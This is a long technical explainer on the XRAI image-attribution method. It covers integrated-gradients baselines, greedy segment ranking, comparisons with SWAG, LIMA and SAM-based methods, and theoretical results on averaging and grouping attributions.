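XRAI drops segments smaller than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels on each side. Segment borders usually run along edges in the photograph, and the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together, so widening the segment includes both. Widening affects small segments most. A 4 × 5 pixel segment grows to as much as 14 × 15, about ten times its original area, and most of its score then comes from the surrounding pixels.

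### One attribution per pixel

The attributions come from IG with a black and a white baseline. Kapishnikov and colleagues preferred this pair to several random baselines, which give a different map on every run and can create spurious patterns where pixels happen to be close to the noise. A pixel of brightness x differs from black by x and from white by 1 − x, so the two distances add to 1 for every pixel, and they conclude from this that all pixels have an equal chance of receiving attribution. But the two differences have opposite signs, so the attributions can still cancel, as they do for a mid-grey pixel in a linear model.

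With three colour channels and two baselines, IG produces six numbers per pixel, which must be combined into one for XRAI. Averaging or summing over the baselines gives the same ranking of segments. Summing the signed values across channels preserves completeness and lets positive and negative attributions offset each other. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Explainability for Image Data* sums absolute values instead to draw its IG maps. That is harmless in a map of single pixels, but in XRAI it would make every segment's score positive and hide the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

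### Adding segments one at a time

XRAI builds up a mask, the set of pixels it has selected so far. The mask M starts empty, and each candidate segment s has a gain:

gain(s) = (sum of attributions of the pixels in s that are not in M) / (number of those pixels)

1. Compute the gain of every remaining segment.
2. Add the segment with the highest gain to the mask, and remove it from the candidates.
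3. Record the new mask.
4. Repeat until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

The gain includes only pixels not yet in the mask, so it changes as the mask grows. Suppose there are three segments, A, B and C. A and B do not overlap, but 6 of C's 8 pixels are also in A. The attributions of those 6 pixels sum to 3.0, and those of the other 2 sum to 0.2.

| Segment | Pixels | Sum of attributions | Gain at the start | Gain after adding A |
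|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | – |
| B | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 8 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

XRAI adds A first, although B has more total attribution. C initially ranks above B, but nearly all of C's attribution comes from pixels it shares with A. Once A is in the mask, C would add only two pixels with low attribution and its gain falls to 0.10, so XRAI adds B second and C last. If XRAI also counted pixels already in the mask, the many overlapping versions of one strong region would fill the top of the ranking.

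A footnote in the XRAI paper gives a second rule, which divides the attribution of the entire mask, including the new region, by its area. In the example, this rule reverses the order of B and C. After A, adding C gives a mask with 5.2 / 12 = 0.43 per pixel, while adding B gives 17 / 50 = 0.34. C ranks higher because it is so small that it barely lowers the mask's average. Kapishnikov and colleagues used this second rule for their published results, so their test scores come from a slightly different algorithm from the one in their pseudocode. They note that counting only the new pixels can work better.

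### From the order to a heatmap

The order in which segments join the mask is their importance ranking. The pixels of A would be the hottest on the heatmap, then those of B, then the two new pixels of C. Pixels that join in the same step share a rank, so the map consists of patches of uniform value.

A segment added later can have a higher gain than one added earlier. Suppose segment D has 8 pixels. The 4 that overlap A have attributions that sum to 0, and the other 4 sum to 2.8. D's gain starts at 0.35, below A's 0.50, so A is added first. D's gain then rises to 0.70 because only its 4 new pixels count. These pixels rank below A's even though their average attribution is higher.

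Users often display only the top of the ranking. In the XRAI paper's photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3 percent of the image area shows one bird and the top 10 percent shows both. *Chapter 4. Explainability for Image Data* gives code for this, but its example labels the result the top 30 percent after cutting the map at the 60th percentile, which would normally keep 40 percent of the pixels. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2023), which compared regions chosen by people with regions chosen by saliency methods, kept the top 5 percent. It first averaged each pixel of the XRAI map with its neighbours to make the map comparable with those from other methods. This smoothing blurs the segment borders, so XRAI maps from different studies do not all show sharply bounded regions.

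### What the designers wanted to fix

Kapishnikov and colleagues found that IG can be unreliable for single pixels. They simulated a model's output for images of two pixels. The output was 1 when both pixels had the value 127, took random values below 0.5 at the other points of a 20 × 20 grid, and varied smoothly between grid points. Changing either pixel from 127 makes the output drop sharply, so both matter, yet in some simulations IG gave one of them an attribution of zero. This happens because the straight path to the peak passes through the random values, and the slopes there determine how IG divides the total attribution between the two pixels, although those slopes are unrelated to the peak.

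Completeness determines the sum of the two attributions, so the sum does not have this problem. This is why Kapishnikov and colleagues trust regions more than pixels. But the region in the simulation is the whole image. Completeness does not determine the sum over a segment that covers only part of an image, so summing within segments needs a further argument.

Their second example is a photograph of a cat and a dog, explained for the class "cat". Plain gradients mark the outlines of both animals. IG attributions vary in sign from pixel to pixel, but their sum is positive inside a box around the cat and negative inside a box around the dog. Kapishnikov and colleagues explain this with an image to which the animals are added one at a time. Adding the cat raises the output from near 0 to 1, and then adding the dog lowers it to 0.6, so the dog should receive −0.4. XRAI would rank the cat near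 the top and the dog at the bottom. The dog's negative total depends on using softmax scores, which sum to 1 across classes, so raising the score for "dog" lowers the scores for other classes. With logits, the dog's total could be near zero.

Scoring regions was also meant to make the maps easier to read, and Kapishnikov and colleagues cite earlier work that found regions easier to understand than scattered pixels. Grad-CAM also produces smooth regions, but only as a side effect of enlarging a coarse map from inside the network. Its maps tend to grow outwards from one spot, and in a photograph with two snails the highest-scoring area shifts into the gap between them. XRAI can select separate areas, and on an image of a Sussex spaniel it picked out both eyes and the snout.

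Kapishnikov and colleagues stress that XRAI has no rule favouring segments that look meaningful to people. This is true of how XRAI selects segments, but the candidate segments follow colour edges, where people see the borders of objects. A crisp outline around a bird in an XRAI map therefore comes from the photograph and is not evidence that the classifier used the outline, or that it used the whole bird rather than a part of it.

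XRAI divides by area, so a small segment with strong pixels can rank first, as the spaniel's eyes did. *Chapter 4. Explainability for Image Data* instead says that XRAI would not rank a cockatoo's eye highly even if the eye's pixels had high attributions, and that this protects against small patches with spuriously high scores. Any such protection comes from the 20-pixel minimum and from the widening, which mixes the eye with the plumage around it.

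### What a segment can hide

Within a segment, XRAI keeps only the average attribution. If 10 pixels in a segment of 100 have attributions of 0.5 and the rest have 0, the gain is 0.05, and the segment ranks below one where every pixel has 0.06. If another 10 pixels have −0.5, the gain is zero, the same as for a patch of wall that doesn't affect the network's output. A smaller segment at a lower scale may isolate the pixels with high attributions, but only if a colour edge surrounds them.

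Texture is a harder case. A network might recognise a zebra by the alternation of black and white, which is a property of many stripes together. A fine segmentation separates the stripes, and a coarse one may merge them with the animal's surroundings. If a network relies on the fine texture of grass, its attributions would spread thinly over a whole meadow, and no segment would stand out.

A feature can lack an edge. In the MNIST experiment, the brightness of the planted patch encodes the digit, and for a 0 the patch is black, like the background around it. IG with a white baseline could still give the patch a high attribution, but the segmentation algorithm puts it in the same segment as the background, which dilutes its score.

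Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* recommends XRAI for natural, higher-contrast photographs with several objects. Because XRAI depends on edges, the document advises against it for low-contrast images in a single shade, such as X-rays, and recommends plain IG, which does not need edges. It also warns against using XRAI on panoramas and other very tall or wide images, and notes that very large images may take a long time to process.

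### Software and availability

Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) publishes open-source code for XRAI in its *Saliency Library*, along with IG, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and several other methods. The user supplies a function that runs the model and returns the gradients, so the code works with any machine-learning framework. By default, XRAI takes 100 IG steps per baseline, so with two baselines it needs 200 gradient computations per image. It also has a fast mode that gives an approximate result.

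The library has changed little recently. *saliency 0.2.1* was released in beta on 20 March 2024. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded the last change to the repository on the same day and listed the repository as archived (read-only) in June 2025. But in March 2026 its GitHub page had no archive notice and still invited contributions. The code is probably still open to changes, but it may not be actively maintained. PAIR also states that the library is not an official Google product.

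Google Cloud offers a commercial version of XRAI in Vertex Explainable AI. Its *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes the same three steps as the paper: IG from black and white baselines, segmentation, and ranking by attribution density. The service also lets customers use a blurred copy of the image as the baseline. Google Cloud deprecated the service on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. Until then, XRAI will still run there but get no new features. Google recommends the open-source libraries SHAP and LIME instead, but neither contains XRAI, so anyone who wants the same maps after the shutdown will need PAIR's code.

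### SWAG and segments that follow the gradients

In *SWAG* (2021), Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues criticise XRAI for segmenting images without regard to the classifier. Segmenting by colour may split a region that the network treats as a unit. XRAI reduces this problem by using overlapping segments and widening them, but neither step uses information about how the network processes the image.

SWAG (Superpixels Weighted by Average Gradients) is much simpler than XRAI. It divides the image once into about 300 non-overlapping segments, usually called superpixels, and scores each one by the average size of the gradients inside it. The gradients come from guided backpropagation, a variant of backpropagation that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SWAG needs only one forward and one backward pass.

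The superpixels come from SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels around cluster centres. A pixel joins a nearby centre that resembles it in colour and position. Hartley and colleagues add the gradient map as a third kind of resemblance, so the distance from a pixel to a centre becomes

D = √[(d_c / w_c)² + (d_s / w_s)² + (d_g / w_g)²]

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s the distance in the image and d_g the difference in gradient size. Each is scaled by a constant, w_c, w_s or w_g, and a larger constant gives it less influence. Two neighbouring pixels of the same brown can now fall into different superpixels if the network is sensitive to only one of them. A third version of SWAG uses only position and gradients.

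Hartley and colleagues compared the methods with a deletion test, which sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero first and measures the area under the curve of the falling softmax score. They also used a test called remove and retrain. It deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training and validation images, trains a new network on what remains and measures its accuracy, so that the network is no longer facing images unlike its training data. Lower scores are better in both. These are the results for ResNet50, with the deletion scores and run times from ImageNet:

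| Method | Deletion | Retrain, bird species | Retrain, dog breeds | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.344 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.364 | 4.76 |
| XRAI | 0.137 | – | – | 30.57 |
| SWAG, colour | 0.119 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.18 |
| SWAG, colour and gradients | 0.109 | 0.172 | 0.319 | 0.18 |
| SWAG, gradients only | 0.095 | 0.179 | 0.324 | 0.10 |
| Guided backpropagation, single pixels | 0.074 | 0.231 | 0.435 | – |

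SWAG with gradient-only superpixels had a better deletion score than XRAI in all eight combinations of four datasets and two networks. With ordinary colour superpixels, SWAG's advantage was often tiny, and XRAI scored better on dog breeds with ResNet50, at 0.117 against 0.123 (lower is better). We cannot tell from this comparison whether XRAI's segments explain its worse scores, because SWAG also uses different attributions. The choice of attributions strongly affects the score. When Hartley and colleagues replaced guided backpropagation with plain gradients in SWAG, the deletion score on ResNet50 rose from 0.119 to 0.190, no better than the 0.188 they got from a simple edge detector.

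LIME allows a cleaner test of the segments. It hides random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. Hartley and colleagues changed only how they made the superpixels. On ResNet50, the deletion score improved from 0.126 with colour to 0.108 with colour and gradients, and to 0.099 with gradients alone. The order was the same on VGG16, an older network. These results support the objection to colour segments, to the extent that the deletion test can be trusted.

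The last row of the table is direct evidence on whether grouping makes maps more faithful, because SWAG and the single-pixel map start from the same attributions and SWAG only averages them within superpixels. Averaging worsened the deletion score, raising it from 0.074 to at least 0.095, but made the scores after retraining much better. On dog breeds, the single-pixel map did worse than the 0.393 scored by a map that ranks pixels only by their distance from the centre of the image.

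The two tests probably favour different shapes. Changing a few scattered pixels can disrupt a trained network's prediction, so the deletion test favours methods that score single pixels. A network that trains on images with scattered holes can learn to fill them in from the neighbouring pixels, but not when a whole region is missing. The retraining test therefore favours methods that remove connected regions, even if those regions are no closer to what the original network used. Similarly, using more superpixels improved SWAG's deletion score, but using more than 200 to 300 made its maps worse at locating the object.

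XRAI has no retraining scores because it was too slow for Hartley and colleagues to run on all the images. It took about 31 seconds per image, more than 170 times as long as SWAG, while LIME took under six seconds. This contradicts *Chapter 4. Explainability for Image Data*, which lists speed relative to LIME as one of XRAI's possible advantages. IG was probably not what made XRAI slow, since LIME typically runs the network 1,000 times and was still faster. XRAI's time was also nearly the same on both networks, which suggests that most of it went into handling the segments. After adding each segment, XRAI has to recompute the gain of every remaining one.

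### Segments from foundation models

Colour segmentation looks outdated compared with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large neural network that Meta released in 2023. SAM can outline objects in almost any photograph, including kinds of objects it had no labels for. It can keep a striped shirt in one segment or separate a brown dog from a brown sofa. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) illustrates problems with colour methods using images in which SLIC superpixels grouped unrelated pixels and broke up coherent features, producing scattered or diluted heatmaps. This evidence is a set of pictures, so it mainly concerns how the heatmaps look.

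Explain Any Concept (EAC), one of the first methods to use SAM for attribution, treats each SAM segment as a concept and estimates its Shapley value. Doing this directly takes a lot of computation because the classifier must run on many combinations of segments. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) describes how EAC instead fits a simpler stand-in model to the classifier for each image and computes the Shapley values from that. The values can be wrong if the stand-in approximates the classifier poorly. The survey also warns that on medical images EAC could explain a prediction with unrelated concepts.

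*ShapBPT* (2026) identifies a more basic limitation, which is that EAC can only distribute credit among the segments that SAM proposes. Its faithfulness therefore depends entirely on whether those segments capture every relevant region. If a classifier recognises a husky by the texture of the snow, and SAM outlines the dog, the trees and the snow as one segment each, no calculation on those segments can show that the texture mattered. Better outlines do not solve this problem, because parts of what a person sees as one object can have very different effects on the network.

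Methods that split credit down a hierarchy, such as from a dog to its head and then to its ear, also cannot use SAM's masks directly. *ShapBPT* describes the masks as a flat set with many overlaps and no record of which masks are parts of others. It proposes painting them onto the image from largest to smallest to remove the overlaps, then merging neighbours into a tree, but leaves this for future work. XRAI would not need these steps because its gain counts only new pixels and so already handles overlaps. It would still need other segments to cover any areas that SAM leaves out.

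Shapley methods over SAM segments still have the baseline problem. *LCE* (2024), which adapts the approach to ultrasound scans, found that blacking out segments made the scores unfaithful. Benign tumours look much like black blocks on these scans, and the classifier diagnosed an all-black image as benign with 96 percent probability. Blacking out any segment therefore adds something that resembles a benign tumour, so the segment's score mixes its own effect with that of the black patch.

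*VALE* (2024) reverses the order of attribution and segmentation. It finds the point with the highest SHAP score, then gives SAM that point as a prompt and displays the object that SAM outlines. The picture is clean, but the classifier determines only the prompt point. If a network recognised a dog by its collar, the highest score might fall on the collar and SAM might outline the whole dog, giving the user a convincing explanation that covers too large a region.

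The method in this group most similar to XRAI is LIMA, introduced in *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025). It also ranks regions by adding them one at a time, and the regions can come from SAM or a superpixel algorithm. XRAI computes its attributions once and then sums them, so apart from overlaps, a region's score does not depend on which others are already in the mask. LIMA runs the network on the partial image at every step and measures how much each candidate region improves it. If one eye is enough to identify a dog, LIMA would give the second eye a low score after adding the first, while XRAI would score both eyes highly if both had high attributions.

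This approach requires many more runs of the network. A simple search over 50 regions tries 50 candidates in the first step, 49 in the second and so on, for a total of 1,275. LIMA avoids some of this work by also using the weakest candidates at each step to build the ranking from the bottom, which made it 1.6 times as fast as the simple search. Chen and colleagues report that LIMA improved insertion scores by an average of 36.3 percent and deletion scores by 39.6 percent. Part of that gain is to be expected, because LIMA chooses regions partly by the network's confidence in the partial image, and an insertion test measures nearly the same thing.

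Chen and colleagues also tested LIMA on vision transformers, which cut an image into square tiles and exchange information between them instead of using convolutional layers. LIMA needs only the network's outputs, so it works the same way on any architecture. XRAI should also run on transformers, because it needs only the gradients at the pixels. But Kapishnikov and colleagues tested it only on two convolutional networks, Inception and ResNet50, so their results may not hold for transformers.

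## What can be proved about averaging and grouping

XRAI relies on two mathematical claims. The first is that a black and a white baseline together treat pixels of every brightness equally, and the second is that the sum of the attributions over a region shows how much the region matters. Both claims can be tested on models small enough to work out by hand.

### The equal-weight argument

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that black and white baselines treat all pixels equally because a pixel's distances from the two always add up to 1. But IG uses the signed differences, which for a pixel of brightness x are x and x − 1. Let g_B be the gradient at the pixel averaged along the path from black, and g_W the same for the path from white. The averaged attribution is

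½ [x g_B + (x − 1) g_W]

In a linear model both gradients equal the pixel's weight w, and the formula reduces to (x − ½)w.

| Pixel | From black | From white | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, x = 0 | 0 | −w | −w/2 |
| Mid-grey, x = 0.5 | w/2 | −w/2 | 0 |
| White, x = 1 | w | 0 | w/2 |

The blind spot has moved from black to mid-grey. This helps with the black beetle, whose pixels now get attributions as large as those of white pixels, but a mid-grey elephant would be missing from the map.

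The equal-weight argument does hold if one averages the absolute values of the attributions. In a linear model, every pixel then gets |w|/2, whatever its brightness. But the result is the plain gradient map divided by two, and it no longer satisfies completeness, which XRAI needs for its region scores.

Averaging over a black and a white baseline has one provable advantage over using black alone. Suppose someone stores all photographs as negatives, with 0 for white and 1 for black, and adapts the network to match. The averaged IG map would stay the same, because the pair would still consist of one black and one white picture. The map from an all-zero baseline alone would change, because that baseline would now be a white picture.

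### Any distribution of baselines

The same calculation works for EG with any distribution of baselines. Let x′ be the pixel's brightness in a random baseline, m the mean of x′, and g the gradient at the pixel averaged along the path from that baseline. Then

EG = E[(x − x′) g] = (x − m) E[g] − Cov(x′, g)

The covariance is positive if the gradient tends to be higher on paths from baselines where the pixel is bright, and negative if it tends to be lower. In a linear model the gradient is constant, so the covariance is zero and EG gives (x − m)w. A single baseline made of the mean values would give the same map. For uniform noise the mean is mid-grey, so the blind spot is the same as for the black and white pair. With training images, each pixel's blind spot is its own average brightness over the training set.

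The formula also supports one of Kapishnikov and colleagues' objections to random baselines. They tested only four uniform noise images, and the mean of four such values varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 0.14. In a linear model, two neighbouring mid-grey pixels with the same weight can therefore get attributions of opposite sign. Black and white baselines do not create this pattern.

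A pixel at its average value can correctly receive a zero. EG explains how an output differs from the average output, and in a linear model such a pixel contributes nothing to that difference. The zero is misleading only if readers take it to mean that the network ignores the pixel.

In a nonlinear model, the covariance can give such a pixel a nonzero attribution. For a mid-grey pixel with black and white baselines, the formula gives (g_B − g_W)/4, so the attribution is zero only if the average gradient is the same on both paths, as it is when the output changes steadily with brightness. A one-pixel grey detector with output 4x(1 − x), for example, gives 1 at mid-grey and 0 at black and white. Its gradient averages 2 on the path from black and −2 on the path from white, so the pixel gets an attribution of 1, the whole output.

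Nonlinearity may also just move the blind spot. If the output is x², averaging over black and white baselines gives an attribution of x² − ½, which is zero at a brightness of about 0.71. In any model that adds up a separate continuous function f of each pixel, the attribution is f(x) minus the average of f over the baselines. A continuous function takes its average value somewhere, so for every distribution of baselines, each pixel has at least one brightness at which its attribution is zero. Averaging still helps, because the position of the blind spot then depends on the network. With a single black baseline, a black pixel gets zero attribution in every network, even one that relies on it completely.

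When pixels interact, the attributions also depend on how the pixels vary together in the baselines. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives an example with the output x₁x₂ and the image (1, 1). If the baselines are all black or all white with equal probability, as with XRAI's pair of baselines, their average output is 0.5 and the attributions sum to 0.5. If each pixel is independently black or white with equal probability, as in black-and-white static, the average output is 0.25 and the attributions sum to 0.75. Each pixel is black half the time in both cases, so the cases differ only in how the pixels vary together.

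### Baseline conventions and axioms

People often justify Shapley-value attributions by saying that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies certain axioms. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* objects that researchers apply the rule in several ways that give very different results, so its uniqueness does not settle which attributions to use. These ways include using a single baseline, random baselines, or a conditional convention, which averages the model's output over the training examples that match the input on all the present features.

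The conditional convention avoids unrealistic mixtures of two inputs, but it can credit features that the model never uses. In the paper's experiment, a linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients used only three of the ten features. The conditional convention gave nonzero attributions to the other seven, while a single baseline gave them zero. When a tiny amount of noise was added to the data, no two patients matched exactly on any feature, and the conditional convention gave all ten features identical attributions.

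The paper also says that the blind spot of a single baseline can be useful. Someone refused a loan may want to know only about things they can change. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets an attribution of zero and the explanation covers only the other features. The paper recommends random baselines when no single baseline is compelling. For a photograph, this supports averaging only if the user has no particular comparison in mind.

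Averaging preserves most of IG's axioms. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that a pixel the network ignores still gets zero attribution, and that two networks that compute the same function still get the same attributions. Other axioms, such as symmetry, need new conditions. Symmetry normally requires equal attributions for two pixels that play the same role in the network and have the same value. After averaging, this holds only if swapping the two pixels leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged. Uniform noise meets this condition, but training photographs with sky at the top and grass at the bottom generally do not.

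Averaging over baselines also weakens the sensitivity axiom. With one baseline, if the image differs from the baseline in a single pixel and the outputs differ, that pixel must get a nonzero attribution. The averaged version requires this only if the output at the image differs from the average output of the baselines. In a linear model with black and white baselines, the output for a mid-grey pixel differs from both baseline outputs but equals their average, so the averaged method can give that pixel zero attribution and still satisfy its version of the axiom.

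The axioms do not single out IG either. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* states that IG is the only method that satisfies five particular axioms, but Lundstrom and colleagues show that this holds only with a sixth axiom, which forbids negative attributions when the output never falls on the way from baseline to image. The original argument used a theorem about sharing costs, which assumes that more demand never lowers the total cost, but a neural network's output can fall as its inputs increase.

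### From the whole image to a region

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue from completeness that, of two regions, the one with the larger total attribution should matter more to the classifier. They cite sensitivity-n, which Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, their attributions sum to the change in output when those features are removed.

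When n is the total number of features, sensitivity-n is the same as completeness, so IG satisfies it. Grouping pixels into regions requires sensitivity-n for smaller sets of features too. Ancona and colleagues prove that IG satisfies it for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. They argue that this is because one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to describe interactions between features.

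Attributions that sum to the change in output from the baseline cannot always match the effect of removing each pixel. For a network with output x₁x₂, the image (1, 1) and an all-zero baseline, IG gives each pixel ½, but setting either pixel to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. No other attributions would match these drops, since each pixel would need 1 and the two must sum to 1. If the output is instead x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, IG again gives each pixel ½, but setting just one pixel to 0 leaves the output at 1.

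| Output | IG, each pixel | Loss from removing one pixel | Gain from adding one pixel to a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ (needs both) | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ (needs either) | ½ | 0 | 1 |

In both rows the attribution is the average of the loss and the gain. The same holds for any region when the baseline is zero and the model's pixels interact only in pairs, through products such as x₁x₂. If both pixels of a pair lie inside the region, the sum of the region's attributions includes their whole interaction. If the region's border separates them, the sum includes only half of it, while removing the region eliminates all of it. The sum therefore differs from the effect of removal by half of the interactions across the border.

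This gives grouping a better justification than completeness does. If a segment contains most of the pixels that interact with one another, its sum is close to the effect of removing it. This does not hold for a single pixel, because all its interactions are with other pixels. Whether segments based on colour contain the right pixels depends on the network and cannot be settled by algebra. The averaging rule also fails for interactions among three or more pixels, which deep networks have. With output x₁x₂x₃, a region of two pixels gets ⅔, but removing it lowers the output by 1 and adding it to a black image changes nothing, so the average of the two effects is ½.

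An experiment by Lundstrom and colleagues may show this kind of redundancy in a real network. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they found the neurons in one layer of ResNet-152 that contributed most to the summed IG attributions around the right-hand light. When they switched off the top 1 percent of these neurons, the attributions moved to the left-hand light and the network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. The network did not need those neurons, even though the right-hand light had a high total attribution. This is only one photograph, and switching off neurons is not the same as removing pixels, but the result fits a network for which either light is enough.

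Since exact agreement is impossible, Ancona and colleagues measured the correlation between the sum of a set's attributions and the effect of removing that set. They removed random sets of features from a thousand examples per dataset. Hiding pixels one at a time gave the best attributions for small sets, while IG better captured the joint effect of many features. On a very shallow text classifier, which behaved almost linearly, all the methods agreed and the correlation was nearly perfect. The sets consisted of scattered features, though, so the results are only weak evidence about connected regions. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) introduced a version that removes random sets of segments, which is closer to what XRAI assumes.

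### Noise and opposing evidence

The other reason to sum over regions is that errors in single-pixel attributions may cancel. If the errors are independent and average zero, taking the mean over 400 pixels reduces the typical error to a twentieth. But neighbouring pixels feed many of the same units in the network, so their errors are probably correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the typical error falls only to about a third, and enlarging the region barely reduces it further.

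Completeness makes these errors cancel only over the whole image, so one segment's attribution can be 0.3 too high and another's 0.3 too low without affecting the total.

Positive and negative shares can also partly cancel, as in Kapishnikov and colleagues' picture of a cat and a dog. They give the dog a share of −0.4 in the "cat" score, because adding the dog after the cat lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. That share depends on the order in which the animals are added. If the dog comes first, the "cat" score presumably stays near 0, and adding the cat then raises it to 0.6, so the dog's share is about 0 and the cat's is about 0.6. Completeness fixes only the total, which is 0.6 in both orders.

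IG uses neither order, because it fades in both animals at once. A toy classifier with 1,000 classes shows how much this can matter. Its logit for "cat" rises steadily from 0 to 14 as the cat fades in, its logit for "dog" rises from 0 to 13.6 as the dog does, and all other logits stay at 0. The cat alone scores 0.999, and both animals together score 0.60, much as in the example. IG gives the cat about +2.2 and the dog about −1.6. These cannot be the effects of adding or removing an animal, since the score always stays between 0 and 1. They are so large because both logits keep rising over the last third of the path while the score hardly moves, and IG attributes a large gain to the cat and a large loss to the dog there. The sizes therefore mean little, but the signs are right, so XRAI would still rank the cat first and the dog last.

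If the cat and the dog had the same colour and the segmentation merged them, the segment's total would be 0.6. Real evidence would cancel, and the total would hide that half of the segment counts against the prediction. Kapishnikov and colleagues also show a photograph of a balloon where areas with strong single-pixel attributions drop out of the XRAI map because they sum to nearly zero. They consider this an improvement, which it is if the strong attributions were noise. But a patch with equal amounts of real evidence for and against "balloon" would drop out in the same way.

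When positive and negative attributions cancel within a segment, they are probably noise in some cases and real evidence in others. On Inception V3, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output, which suggests that many of the signs are noise. On a smaller network for handwritten digits, hiding pixels with negative attributions raised the score, so the negative evidence was real. We cannot tell the two cases apart from a segment's sum. Repeating the calculation on slightly different versions of the image might help, because noise should change between runs while real evidence should mostly stay the same.

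### The proposition behind Weighted IG

Tran and colleagues prove that Weighted IG, which averages over baselines unevenly, should do better than equal weights if baselines with better fitness scores have at least as much relevance, on average over many images, as those with worse scores. A baseline's relevance is the share of its total positive attribution that falls on truly relevant pixels.

The proposition then follows from arithmetic, because giving larger weights to larger numbers never lowers their average. Suppose three baselines, in order of fitness, have average relevance of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Their weighted average is 0.44, compared with 0.40 for equal weights. The only substantive claim is the assumption, which Tran and colleagues could check only against outlines that people had drawn.

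The proposition also describes a slightly different method from Weighted IG. It uses the average weight for each place in the ranking, whereas Weighted IG calculates new weights for every image. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their experiments to address it. The proposition also discards negative attributions before averaging, while Weighted IG averages the signed values, and they do not discuss this difference. In a linear model, a mid-grey pixel with a positive weight has a positive attribution relative to a black baseline, which the proposition counts in full. In the Weighted IG map, the negative attribution relative to a white baseline cancels some or all of it.

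Another theorem assumes that Weighted IG's relevance on an image exceeds the average relevance of equal weighting by some margin. If the margin is 0.1 and one picks 150 pixels at random in proportion to their attributions, the chance that the sample fails to show the advantage is at most 5 percent. The theorem describes how easily one could detect an advantage, but because it assumes the advantage exists, it gives no reason to expect one on a particular image.

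### Impossibility theorems

The most general negative result is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It applies to every method that is complete and linear, including IG. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the output behaves near the image, for instance whether brightening a pixel slightly would raise or lower the output. The user may apply any rule to the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often the rule is right when the output rises and how often it is right when the output falls, in each case for the model on which the rule does worst. They prove that these two rates cannot sum to more than 1, which is the sum a coin toss achieves.

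Two one-pixel models show how this happens. The first outputs the pixel's value, x. The second model's output rises from 0 to 0.6 as x goes from 0 to 0.4, falls to 0.4 at x = 0.6, and rises to 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 for black, 0.5 for mid-grey and 1 for white. In both models, IG therefore gives a mid-grey pixel an attribution of ½ from a black baseline, −½ from a white one and 0 on average. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The proof builds such pairs in general by adjusting the model away from the image until the attributions match.

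The theorem covers averaging because Bilodeau and colleagues define IG with a distribution of baselines and require only that some lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the baselines are training images, one that differs enough at the pixel meets this requirement. Adding more baselines therefore does not help. The theorem as stated does not cover weighted IG, because the weights depend on extra runs of the whole network, so a pixel's attribution no longer depends only on its own function.

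The theorem also covers grouping. An appendix extends the result from single features to groups, and the user's rule can be any function of the attributions, including sums over segments. XRAI's segments depend only on the photograph, so two networks with the same attributions for a photograph also get the same XRAI map. Grouping cannot restore information that the attributions have lost. The theorem applies to XRAI even though Bilodeau and colleagues list it among methods that find important regions by masking the image, because XRAI computes its map from IG attributions and masks images only when testing the result.

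How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. Ancona and colleagues distinguish local questions, about small changes to the input, from global ones, about the difference from a baseline. Their example is a linear model of two investments, the first returning $1.05 per dollar and the second $10. Someone with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second should put any new money into the second, although the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. IG is a method for global questions. The theorem proves that its attributions need not reveal anything about the effect of small changes, which is a serious problem for someone who reads a bright patch as a place where a small change would alter the prediction. It does not prove that the attributions are wrong about the difference from the baseline.

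The theorem is also about the worst case. It requires a class of models rich enough to include the awkward pairs. Neural networks are rich enough, but training may rarely produce such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a family of simple models, ax^n − x, where a is random. Under mild conditions on the baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25 to 50 percent of these models.

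They also tested trained networks, including ones for handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs. They changed single pixels by up to 10 percent of their range and checked whether IG predicted the direction or size of the effect. On the images, IG did little better than chance. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better, even though the theorem does not cover them and plain gradients are provably reliable for small enough changes. This suggests that the effect of changing one pixel in a photograph is hard to predict with any of these methods. The experiments used IG with single baselines and did not group pixels, so they do not show how well averaged maps or XRAI would predict the effect of changing a whole region, which is the more useful question.

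The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest getting around it by running the network on many altered copies of the image and measuring the behaviour in question directly. For a ten-pixel watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's sensitivity to it more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms, provided the network's output cannot change too steeply.

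## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

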